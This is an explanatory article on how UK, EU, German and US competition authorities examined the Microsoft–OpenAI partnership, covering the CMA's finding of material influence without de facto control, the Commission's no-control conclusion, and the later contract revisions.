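# Antitrust Scrutiny of the Microsoft–OpenAI Partnership in the UK, EU and US

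## The partnership and why competition authorities looked at it

Microsoft, the American software and cloud-computing company, and OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, have been partners since 2019. Microsoft has committed about $13 billion to OpenAI without buying it, and contracts for computing capacity, technology and revenue link the two companies. From late 2023, competition authorities in the UK, the EU and the US each asked whether the arrangement amounted to a merger or restricted competition in some other way. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission both concluded that their merger rules did not cover the partnership, and neither went on to decide whether it harms competition. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead began with a study of several such partnerships.

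### What Microsoft got for its money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits everyone. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any returns above that cap would go to the nonprofit.

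The CMA's decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), is the fullest public account of the deal, although the companies had many figures removed as confidential. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another undisclosed sum in October 2024. The CMA put the total at over $13 billion. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US investors, lists $13.0 billion in commitments, of which Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion by the end of June 2026.

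Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had few formal powers over it. The nonprofit ran OpenAI through a management company that it wholly owned. Microsoft's voting rights gave it only the usual protections for a financial investor, and it could not appoint a director. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to appoint one to the nonprofit's board, but it never did. It later held a non-voting observer's seat for some months. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

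Microsoft's hold on OpenAI came from commercial contracts, and the most important were probably those for compute, the specialised computing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Large models need great numbers of accelerator chips linked together, which few companies can supply at scale. Under the 2023 agreement, which was to run until 2030, Microsoft built supercomputers, and OpenAI had to buy their capacity and run everything else on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

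Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, apart from the rights OpenAI kept for itself and some exclusions, notably for AGI. Under this licence, Microsoft used OpenAI's models in Copilot, the assistant in its office software, Windows and Bing. OpenAI sold access to the same models through ChatGPT and through its API, which lets other companies' software use them. Each company paid the other a share of the revenue it earned from OpenAI's technology.

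### How the terms loosened

In a statement of 21 January, Microsoft (2025) gave up its exclusivity over new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which meant that OpenAI had to offer it a contract before going to anyone else. It also let OpenAI build further capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with the investors SoftBank and MGX and the software company Oracle. The venture planned to spend $100 billion initially. The API stayed exclusive to Azure. The January changes were the only revisions described here that the CMA could take into account before it closed its inquiry in March 2025.

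The treatment of AGI was another difficulty. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft would then risk losing access to later models. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build its own AGI.

The companies rewrote their agreement in October, when OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's resulting stake at about 27%, worth about $135 billion; without the latest funding rounds, it would have been 32.5%. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. An independent panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft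 became free to pursue AGI alone or with others. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models made after AGI. The API would remain exclusive to Azure until AGI, though Microsoft told investors on its earnings call the next day that this would last "until AGI or through 2030".

The October agreement let OpenAI place new compute orders with any provider, but it also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

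The API clause soon came under pressure. Windows Central reported that OpenAI reached a $50 billion agreement in February 2026 with Amazon, a rival cloud provider. In a joint statement published by Microsoft, Microsoft and OpenAI said their own contract had not changed. They said Microsoft still had its exclusive licence and would keep receiving a share of revenue from OpenAI's deals with other clouds. "Stateless" API calls, which a model answers without stored memory of earlier calls, would run on Azure even when sold through Amazon.

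That position lasted about two months. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced, in the same words, an amended agreement, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counted as at least the third revision since the start of 2025. Under the terms now in force:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. Azure is still its "primary" cloud and gets new products first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.
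- Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, at the old percentage and up to a total cap, whatever happens with AGI. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to about 25% by June 2026, but its business with OpenAI has grown. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June, and Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

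### Merger control and conduct rules

Competition law can reach a deal like this by two routes, and it fits neither very well.

Merger control rules let an authority review, and if necessary block, a deal that brings two businesses under common control. Their advantage is that the authority can act on the deal's likely effect on competition, without showing that anyone has done anything wrong. But if control has not changed in the way the statute requires, the authority has no power to review the deal, however worrying the effects might be.

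Conduct rules cover anticompetitive agreements and abuse of market power, and they apply whether or not there is a merger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) gives the American example of section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair methods of competition". Under conduct rules, an authority need not show that one company controls the other, but it must show that a particular agreement or practice is unlawful, usually after the companies have adopted it, which can be slow. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argued for stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions in advance, because important intellectual property can change hands before an authority can undo a deal.

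A large investment without a takeover does not fit neatly under either merger control or the rules against anticompetitive conduct. There may be no day on which control clearly passes, only a series of contracts that make one company more dependent on another. Each contract can look ordinary on its own, since exclusive supply deals and technology licences are common and often lawful. Buying a minority stake is not in itself misconduct, even though it changes how much the investor stands to gain when a rival struggles.

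An authority also cannot settle the matter for partnerships in general, because their terms vary. In January 2025, the FTC published a staff report on partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers (FTC, 2025). *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the study found differences in equity, revenue sharing, control and exclusivity from deal to deal. A partnership can favour one model without excluding the others.

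### How the partnership could weaken competition

The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. The CMA set out possible concerns to investigate but never reached a conclusion on them.

Its main worry was foreclosure, which means weakening rivals by denying them an input or customers they need. The input here was OpenAI's foundation models, large models that can support many products. If a business could get a GPT model only through Azure, it might move its data and other computing there too, and a rival cloud provider would lose far more than the sale of the model. Makers of office software face a similar threat because they compete with Microsoft products that already include OpenAI's technology. Giving rivals late access or charging them a higher price would also weaken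 them, even without an outright refusal to supply.

How much harm this does depends on what else the rival can offer. If a cloud provider can sell its customers another model that is nearly as good, few of them will leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* also points to evidence on which rival models remain available, and on how much experience with the old model a user loses by switching. The CMA's work on the cloud market gave some reason to doubt the harm, because it had found by January 2025 that access to models did not yet strongly influence customers' choice of cloud, though it might in future.

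Foreclosure can also deprive rivals of customers. OpenAI buys a great deal of compute, and suppliers have to pay for data centres and chips long before they earn anything. An order from OpenAI would help a rival cloud provider justify that spending. While OpenAI had to buy from Microsoft, no rival could win its orders, and the market for AI computing might have ended up with fewer strong suppliers.

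Microsoft is an important customer, or at least a gatekeeper, for companies that make AI models. If Copilot sent all its work to OpenAI, other developers would lose a route to millions of office workers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), which models this kind of foreclosure, rates Microsoft's ability to do it as high but its actual use of that ability as reduced. Microsoft added Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to Copilot Studio in September 2025 and to Microsoft 365 Copilot in March 2026, and has invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic. This is decent evidence of Microsoft's recent behaviour, but weaker evidence of what it would do if competition and official scrutiny eased.

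The last concern was that Microsoft and OpenAI, which both develop models and offer chatbots, might compete less hard with each other. The CMA named several of Microsoft's own foundation models, including the Turing, Florence and Phi families, so *The Inference Bottleneck* overstates the case when it says that Microsoft has none. Because Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and a share of its revenue, it still earns something when a customer leaves Copilot for ChatGPT. That gives it less reason to cut prices or to spend heavily on a model that would take OpenAI's customers. Much of the lost competition would be in products that Microsoft never built, so it would be hard to observe.

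But the CMA also accepted that such partnerships can bring benefits. They can give a young developer scarce computing capacity and a faster route to market. Without Microsoft's money and computers, OpenAI might have been a weaker competitor.

### Why a part-owner may want to withhold more: an invented example

Whether withholding a model pays is partly a matter of arithmetic. The figures below are invented.

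Suppose OpenAI earns $50 million a year in profit by selling access to its models through a rival cloud. That cloud has $2 billion of business a year, and if OpenAI withdraws its models, some of this business moves to Azure, where Microsoft earns a 40% margin. Each 1% that moves is worth $8 million a year to Microsoft. If Microsoft owned all of OpenAI, it would bear the whole $50 million loss, so withdrawing the models would be profitable only if more than 6.25% of the rival's business moved to Azure (50 divided by 8).

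Now suppose Microsoft bears only a fifth of the loss, or $10 million, and OpenAI's other owners bear the rest. Microsoft still keeps all the gain at Azure. The threshold falls to 1.25%.

| Share of the rival's business that moves to Azure | Azure's gain | Net result if Microsoft owns all of OpenAI | Net result if Microsoft bears a fifth of the loss | OpenAI's other owners, in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
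| 1% | $8m | −$42m | −$2m | −$40m |
| 3% | $24m | −$26m | +$14m | −$40m |
| 10% | $80m | +$30m | +$70m | −$40m |

In the 3% row, a full owner would keep selling to the rival, but a part-owner would rather stop, because most of the cost falls on others. A smaller stake can therefore create a stronger incentive to foreclose the rival.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue includes sales through other clouds, so withholding OpenAI's models from those clouds would cost Microsoft more than the loss on its shareholding alone. That extra loss ends once OpenAI's payments reach the cap agreed in April 2026, because further sales through a rival cloud then bring Microsoft no additional revenue share.

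Microsoft could withhold only with OpenAI's agreement or the power to compel it. OpenAI's other owners lose $40 million in every row of the table, so OpenAI would keep selling if the choice were its own. If 10% of the business moved, Microsoft would gain $70 million and could pay for OpenAI's agreement by covering the $40 million loss. That deal would be an ordinary exclusive contract, which falls under conduct rules. If only 3% moved, Microsoft's $14 million gain could not compensate the other owners, and OpenAI would refuse unless Microsoft already had a contractual right to stop the sale or could determine OpenAI's commercial policy. This is why it mattered so much whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI or only influenced it.

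## How the UK inquiry decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI

The central question in the UK case was whether Microsoft, which could already influence OpenAI's policy, had gained the power to decide it. The CMA announced on 5 March 2025 that Microsoft had not, a ruling that concerned only jurisdiction, and published its full reasoning on 15 April.

### Three levels of control

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation". This means that two businesses come under common ownership or control, and that either the target has enough UK turnover or the two businesses together have more than 25% of the supply of some product or service. If the merger has already happened, the CMA must also refer it for an in-depth investigation within four months of the merger or of receiving notice of the material facts, whichever is later.

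UK law recognises three levels of control:

- Material influence is the ability to influence a company's policy materially without determining it, for example by vetoing proposals.
- De facto control is the ability in practice to determine a company's policy without a controlling shareholding.
- A controlling interest is outright legal control.

"Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and commercial objectives.

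A step up from one level to the next can count as a new merger, even between long-standing partners, but gaining influence within a level does not. Material influence covers a wide range, so an investor can gain considerable power without giving the CMA a new chance to intervene. The CMA sees no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. It looks at the commercial reality of a relationship, so a supply contract can matter as much as votes or board seats if the company depends on it heavily enough.

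The CMA found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which was enough for merger law to apply. It asked only whether that influence had since increased to de facto control.

### Why the 2019 investment was out of reach

Microsoft's first investment might have been reviewable on its own. The CMA's mergers intelligence staff, who look for deals that merit investigation, decided not to pursue it in 2019 because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK.

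The CMA had a second opportunity to investigate on 1 February 2023, when Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new agreement with OpenAI. ChatGPT was already on the market, and Microsoft had just invested $10 billion. The CMA again decided not to investigate. It thought that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since July 2019 and that the new contracts had not changed this. By the time the inquiry began, too much time had passed for the CMA to rely on the original acquisition of influence.

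The 2019 decision was reasonable given what was known then, but it had a lasting effect. Microsoft acquired its influence when OpenAI had no UK business of concern, and by the time OpenAI had become important, it was too late to review that influence.

Microsoft accepted during the inquiry that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The concession probably did Microsoft little harm, because the CMA could no longer act on that influence. It also supported Microsoft's case that nothing had changed.

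### The five days in November 2023

The fight over OpenAI's leadership prompted the CMA to look again at the partnership. On 17 November 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as directors. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new AI laboratory. On 20 November, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The next morning, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any who did leave. That evening, OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

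The CMA thought this created a reasonable chance that Microsoft had gained more control over OpenAI. After examining internal documents, it concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft, which learned of it less than an hour before the public announcement. Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the board and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior OpenAI staff. It heard about the proposed new directors through Altman, and the CMA found that Microsoft's part in choosing them was not decisive.

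This is persuasive about the dismissal. Microsoft had less than an hour's warning that OpenAI's chief executive was going, and a company that controlled OpenAI would be very unlikely to get so little. The evidence about Altman's return is more mixed. The CMA accepted that he might not have come back without Microsoft's active support, and Microsoft's job offers must have made the staff's threat to leave more credible. But the staff and executives also put heavy pressure on the board, and Microsoft could not have produced the result alone. On the new directors, the CMA found that Microsoft's role was not decisive, but a redaction follows that finding, so outsiders cannot see all of the support for it.

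### OpenAI changed its account

In its early submissions, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it, although Microsoft itself acknowledged more influence at the time. OpenAI stressed that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products.

OpenAI had changed its position by 23 September 2024. It now told the CMA that Microsoft had something in relation to "five critical inputs", but the published decision redacts both what Microsoft had and the names of the inputs. OpenAI also gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers.

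There was good reason to be cautious about both accounts. At first OpenAI had an interest in avoiding a merger review. By the autumn of 2024 it was seeking new investors and planning a restructuring, and in October it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence. Attention from a regulator might have helped OpenAI negotiate these plans, though no public evidence shows that this was its motive. The companies' internal documents, particularly those written before the inquiry began, were therefore more useful than their arguments.

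### Investment, computing and licences

Microsoft's formal rights as an investor, described in the first section, suggested that it did not control OpenAI, but in practice it had more influence than those rights implied. The CMA found that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior management and had at times used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. One example predates the 2023 agreements. Another is a strategy document that senior Microsoft managers prepared in August 2023. Redactions hide what Microsoft did in the first case and the option it considered in the second.

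Later events showed limits to this influence. Microsoft's right to a board observer lasted only from December 2023 to July 2024. The nonprofit's board grew from four members to ten by January 2025, and most of them were independent. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from banks. The CMA concluded that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft's money.

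The evidence on compute was less favourable to Microsoft. The CMA said that Microsoft's control of OpenAI's supply of compute gave it a way to exert "significant pressure". Some conduct by Microsoft, which the published text omits, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with certain companies that used other clouds. The CMA thought that Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence even under the looser terms of January 2025, which still had important limits.

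Intellectual property was the third possible source of control. Microsoft had an exclusive licence, and the agreements also contained provisions requiring consent. In March 2024 both companies made submissions about how those provisions worked. The CMA then found "numerous instances" of something in the companies' internal documents that evidently needed further examination. The published decision omits what the companies had said and what the documents showed.

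Some examples are only partly redacted. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a developer whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the developer apparently built its own product using OpenAI's API. OpenAI also discussed putting ChatGPT features into Apple devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content for it to make that deal. In late 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue another project, whose nature is redacted.

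Microsoft pointed to cases in which OpenAI had acted independently. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version of its chatbot aimed at Microsoft's existing customers. In May 2024 it announced ChatGPT features for Google Drive as well as for Microsoft's competing service, OneDrive. These are better evidence of independence than the Apple deal, because a parent company can allow a subsidiary's deals when it has no objection to them, but is less likely to let the subsidiary compete for the parent's own customers, as ChatGPT Enterprise did.

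The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI had found new investors, pursued deals with third parties and loosened its compute arrangements in ways that did not match Microsoft's interests. *Open and shut?*, an analysis by the London law firm Macfarlanes, concludes that companies in later cases will want concrete examples of the smaller partner acting independently.

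### How much did the recent changes matter?

The weakest part of the reasoning is its dependence on timing. The CMA said it had reached its view "particularly in light of recent developments" that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. The main ones came only six weeks before the decision. The CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" had de facto control and ruled only on the partnership "in its current form". It did not say what it would have decided in mid-2024, when Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive supplier.

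Microsoft may never have had de facto control, in which case the January changes only made that conclusion safer. The November 2023 findings fit this view, as does OpenAI's success in raising outside money before the compute terms changed. Alternatively, Microsoft may have had control for a time, or come close to it, until the new terms reduced its influence. The published decision does not rule this out, and many of the passages that might settle the question are redacted.

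Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed their terms partly in response to the inquiry. If so, the CMA obtained some of the benefit of a remedy without ordering one. But the companies had a commercial reason to renegotiate even without an inquiry. OpenAI's demand for compute was growing rapidly, and the CMA linked the changes to that demand.

If Microsoft had gained de facto control in November 2023, the four-month limit might already have expired by March 2025. The CMA did not have to decide whether the limit had expired. It also left open whether the partnership met the turnover or share-of-supply test.

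The decision was closer than the phrase "no change of control" suggests, because at this stage the CMA needed only to believe that a relevant merger situation "may be the case". Given Microsoft's high degree of influence and the lack of a clear threshold, another decision-maker could plausibly have found that standard met. The CMA's conclusion still seems defensible, because de facto control means being able to determine a company's policy, and the unredacted evidence shows that OpenAI bargained with Microsoft and sometimes got what it wanted.

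### Fifteen months, then one day

The CMA's public case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), shows that the CMA invited comments from 8 December 2023 to 3 January 2024, formally launched the merger inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day. Nearly all the work therefore took place before the formal inquiry began.

The inquiry also ended at a politically awkward time. At the start of 2025 the government unexpectedly replaced the CMA's chair. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* describes this as a clear message to do more for growth and investment. The campaign group Foxglove said the Microsoft decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged", and connected it with the government's call for regulators to support growth, according to a BBC report quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*.

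The CMA gave a different explanation. Joel Bamford, its executive director for mergers, said it had looked at "the evidence in the round (including the recent changes)" and found that Microsoft had not moved to de facto control of OpenAI, as IT Pro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported.

Foxglove's suspicion has some basis. The test left the CMA a lot of discretion, the pressure for growth was public, and a full review would have been contentious. Macfarlanes thinks the facts supported the decision but suggests that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid spending political capital on a full review. This is evidence of a motive, but no public document shows that politics changed the outcome. The CMA had also declined to investigate in February 2023, nearly two years before the chair's removal, on the ground that Microsoft's level of influence had not changed.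 Its final decision also contains findings that were uncomfortable for Microsoft, which a regulator anxious to please could have softened.

The CMA said that its ruling "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". Some news coverage made the result sound more favourable than it was. For example, the word "cleared" in Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) suggests that the CMA had examined the effects on competition and found them acceptable.

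### The CMA turns to Microsoft's business software

The CMA has since used a different power to look at Microsoft. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then intervene in how the company operates there. Designation depends on the company's market position, so the CMA does not have to show that Microsoft controls OpenAI or any other company.

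In March 2026 the CMA decided to investigate Microsoft's business software. It chose not to open similar investigations into Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, a decision that Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* called a surprise. Both companies had taken steps to make their clouds work better with others and to address the fees customers pay to move data out. By October, however, the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) said further action could improve customers' choice.

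The software investigation began on 14 May 2026. On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft, citing barriers to switching among its reasons. The proposal covers personal computer operating systems, office software, security software, server operating systems and databases (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The CMA also plans to examine whether customers can choose freely among AI tools and whether other AI providers can compete fairly with Copilot.

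That last question overlaps with the concern about office software that the CMA raised in the OpenAI inquiry and never resolved. But the new investigation concerns Microsoft's own products and will not decide whether the OpenAI partnership was a merger. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) page, updated with consultation responses on 2 December, gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

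### Would the result be different now?

The government has proposed changes to the control tests, but they would probably not alter a case like this. The CMA can currently consider any relevant factor, whereas under the proposal it would have to assess material influence using a closed list. According to Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime*, the list includes shareholdings, board rights, vetoes, access to confidential strategic information, and "commercial, financial, or consultancy arrangements". Microsoft's investment and compute contracts would fall in the last category, and its licence probably would too.

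The law firm Davis Polk says the proposed list would cover de facto control as well and still leave the CMA wide discretion. Norton Rose Fulbright also expects little practical difference. The government announced a Competition Reform Bill on 13 May 2026 to make the changes, but had not published the text by 15 May. The proposal had therefore not yet changed the law under which the CMA decided the Microsoft case.

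OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 settled the size of Microsoft's stake in the restructured company, which the CMA had left uncertain. The CMA's case page lists no step in response, and its last entry is the publication of the full decision in April 2025. The CMA may still have made private enquiries, since its staff can look at a deal without opening a public case.

A stake of about 27% would not have been enough by itself to restart the merger inquiry. Microsoft already had material influence, so the CMA would have needed evidence that the new arrangement let Microsoft determine OpenAI's policy. The later contract changes are mostly evidence against this, because OpenAI can now buy compute and sell its products more freely than it could when the CMA made its decision.

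## Why the European Commission did not treat the deal as a merger

The European Commission could review the partnership under EU merger rules only if Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, and in June 2024 it said that Microsoft had not. Those rules have no equivalent of material influence, which the CMA found Microsoft had held over OpenAI since 2019. Like the CMA's ruling, the Commission's finding concerned jurisdiction and did not assess whether the deal harms competition.

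### What counts as a concentration

The EU Merger Regulation applies only to a concentration, a deal that changes control of a business on a lasting basis. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers, the regulation defines control as rights, contracts or other means that "confer the possibility of exercising decisive influence" over a company. Because the possibility is enough, the Commission does not have to show that an investor has used that influence.

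An investor can have decisive influence over a company without owning a majority of its shares. The Commission sets out its approach in its Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice, and The Global Legal Post's *European Union* summarises how this works in practice. A minority investor can have control if it can veto the company's budget, its business plan or the appointment of its senior managers. Strong economic links can also give an investor control. In one case a stake of 23.93% was enough because the other shareholders were fragmented and rarely attended meetings.

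The EU test therefore differs somewhat from the UK's test for de facto control. An investor with a veto over a company's budget can block its strategy without being able to set one. In the UK that might amount only to material influence, while in the EU it can be control. But an investor with considerable but not decisive influence falls outside the EU regulation.

Microsoft's limited formal rights gave the Commission little basis for finding that it controlled OpenAI. The case involving a 23.93% shareholding would not have helped much either, because that investor could win votes when other shareholders stayed away, whereas at OpenAI the nonprofit ran the business. The better argument for control was economic dependence, since OpenAI relied on Microsoft for its compute and most of its outside money.

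Control must also be lasting, but a fixed-term arrangement can qualify if the term is long enough. The 2030 end date of the compute agreement would therefore probably not have kept the partnership outside the merger rules.

Without a change of control, a deal is not a concentration, and the EU merger regulation does not apply, however large the companies' sales are. A concentration falls under the regulation if those sales are large enough to give it what Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) calls an "EU dimension". The companies must then notify the Commission, which can prohibit the deal or accept remedies, as LexisNexis' *EU merger control* explains.

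OpenAI's sales might also have been too low for an EU merger review, though the Commission did not have to decide this. When Microsoft made its $10 billion investment in January 2023, ChatGPT was about two months old and OpenAI had had little time to earn money in Europe.

### From January to June 2024

The Commission disclosed its interest on 9 January 2024, in one sentence of the press release *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024). The release mainly invited comments on competition in virtual worlds and generative AI. It also announced that the Commission was looking at agreements between large digital companies and AI developers, and "checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI might be reviewable" under the Merger Regulation.

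Two days later Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's head of competition policy, told Bloomberg Television that the interesting question was the "real relationship" between the companies when it came to control (The Star, *Microsoft's 'real relationship' with OpenAI is key EU focus*, 2024).

In April 2024, *Microsoft's $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission would not open a formal merger investigation because Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. Publicly, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had to find a lasting change of control before it could examine competition concerns (Fortune, 2024).

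Vestager confirmed the outcome in a speech in Brussels on 28 June 2024, which IEU Monitoring (2024) republished in full. She said the Commission had reviewed the partnership because of Microsoft's January 2023 investment, Sam Altman's dismissal and return, and the board observer's seat that Microsoft obtained afterwards. The key question was whether Microsoft had acquired lasting control, and "after a thorough review we concluded that such was not the case".

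The Commission has given almost no public reasoning beyond that sentence. No published decision explains what evidence it examined, how it treated OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers, or whether it thought the case was close. The CMA's decision has many redactions, but readers can still follow and dispute its argument.

When the Commission concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, OpenAI still had to buy its compute from Microsoft. The CMA ruled only after the companies had loosened that arrangement. The Commission's earlier conclusion is some evidence that Microsoft never had control, but it is hard to put much weight on it because the Commission published no reasons and applied a somewhat different test from the CMA's.

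### Germany's lower threshold

The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had already applied a lower threshold to the deal. National authorities can review deals that fall outside the EU regulation, and under German law a "material competitive influence" over another company is enough for a concentration, even without control.

In *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, the Bundeskartellamt explained that Microsoft had gained this influence in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. So there had been a concentration under German law, but Microsoft had not necessarily been required to notify it.

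Germany also has a threshold based on the price of a deal. The law firm Noerr explains that a digital company's users and network effects may make it valuable long before it has much turnover. The rule therefore covers expensive purchases of companies with low turnover, if the target has substantial activities in Germany. OpenAI's activities there were not substantial until 2023, and Microsoft already had its influence by then.

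The Bundeskartellamt then considered whether the 2023 agreement had created a new concentration, because strengthening an existing link can sometimes require notification. It found that the link had not deepened in a way that mattered to competition, so the partnership did not have to be notified.

The CMA faced much the same problem, because Microsoft gained its influence over OpenAI before OpenAI had a local business. To bring the partnership within merger control, the EU would have needed both a lower control threshold and a way to cover an investment whose importance became clear only years later.

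Other German cases have failed for similar reasons. A Düsseldorf court ruled in November 2022 that the Bundeskartellamt could not review Meta's purchase of the software company Kustomer because Kustomer had no substantial activities in Germany, according to a law firm's analysis on LexBlog. According to Noerr, the Bundeskartellamt accepted that Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI start-up Inflection was a concentration, but could not review it because Inflection's chatbot had too few German users.

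The German decision also came too early to consider the fight over OpenAI's leadership. *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023) dates the decision to 23 September 2023, and the Bundeskartellamt announced it two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said it would have to re-examine the partnership if Microsoft increased its influence.

### The exclusivity clauses

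The Commission turned to conduct rules, under which it had sent formal information requests to several large technology companies, including Microsoft, in March 2024. According to IEU Monitoring, Vestager announced in the June speech that the Commission was following up with questions about Microsoft's contract with OpenAI to find out whether some of the exclusive terms might harm rivals. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission was putting these questions to Microsoft's rivals.

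She did not identify the clauses. The exclusive terms then in force covered compute, the technology licence and the API, and each could affect different competitors.

According to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*, Microsoft told reporters that it was ready to answer further questions and appreciated the Commission's conclusion that the company did not control OpenAI.

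That conclusion left Microsoft exposed to EU rules on anticompetitive agreements, which apply to deals between independent companies but mostly do not cover a parent's arrangements with a subsidiary it controls. The Bundeskartellamt made the same point about its own decision, saying that because the companies were not affiliated, their cooperation had to comply with competition law.

Article 101 of the EU treaty, one of two provisions the Commission could have used, prohibits agreements that restrict competition. An exclusive contract does not usually break this rule automatically, so the Commission would have had to show that the clauses closed off enough of a market to weaken competition. For the compute clause, it would have needed to know OpenAI's share of demand for AI computing. For the API clause, the important evidence would have been how many businesses would choose a cloud provider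 to get GPT models, and whether rival providers could keep those businesses by offering other models. Microsoft and OpenAI could then have argued that the benefits of exclusivity outweighed the harm, for example because it made building the supercomputers worthwhile.

Article 102 prohibits abuse of a dominant position, so the Commission would first have had to prove that Microsoft dominated a market. That would have been difficult in cloud computing, where Azure is second in the EU to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft is probably stronger in office software, but the Commission would then have had to show that the OpenAI clauses harmed competition in that market.

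The shareholding itself could also raise a conduct question. According to *EU competition law in a nutshell*, the EU's Court of Justice held in *BAT and Reynolds* that buying shares in a competitor does not automatically restrict competition but can influence how the companies behave. However, Vestager's questions were about the exclusivity clauses, and she did not suggest that the stake was unlawful.

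There appears to be no public record of the Commission opening formal proceedings over those clauses. An information request is a preliminary step, and the Commission can drop the matter without announcing a result, so its silence does not show that it found the clauses lawful. A European Commission (2024) policy brief published that September discussed concerns about access to inputs such as data and AI chips, but it gave its authors' views rather than an official position.

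The companies have since given up most of that exclusivity. The Commission could still investigate the old terms, but ordering changes would now achieve less.

Germany's Bundeskartellamt has another power it could use. In September 2024 it found that Microsoft was of "paramount significance for competition across markets", which lets it prohibit certain anticompetitive practices more easily for five years. Its *Proceeding against Microsoft* mentions the OpenAI partnership in describing Microsoft's recent growth. But when the authority announced the finding, it had not decided whether to examine any particular practice (Bundeskartellamt, 2024).

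### Azure and the Digital Markets Act

The Commission's most active work on Microsoft's cloud business now falls under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that places special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. The Commission can designate a gatekeeper based on its market position, without proving an abuse or a merger.

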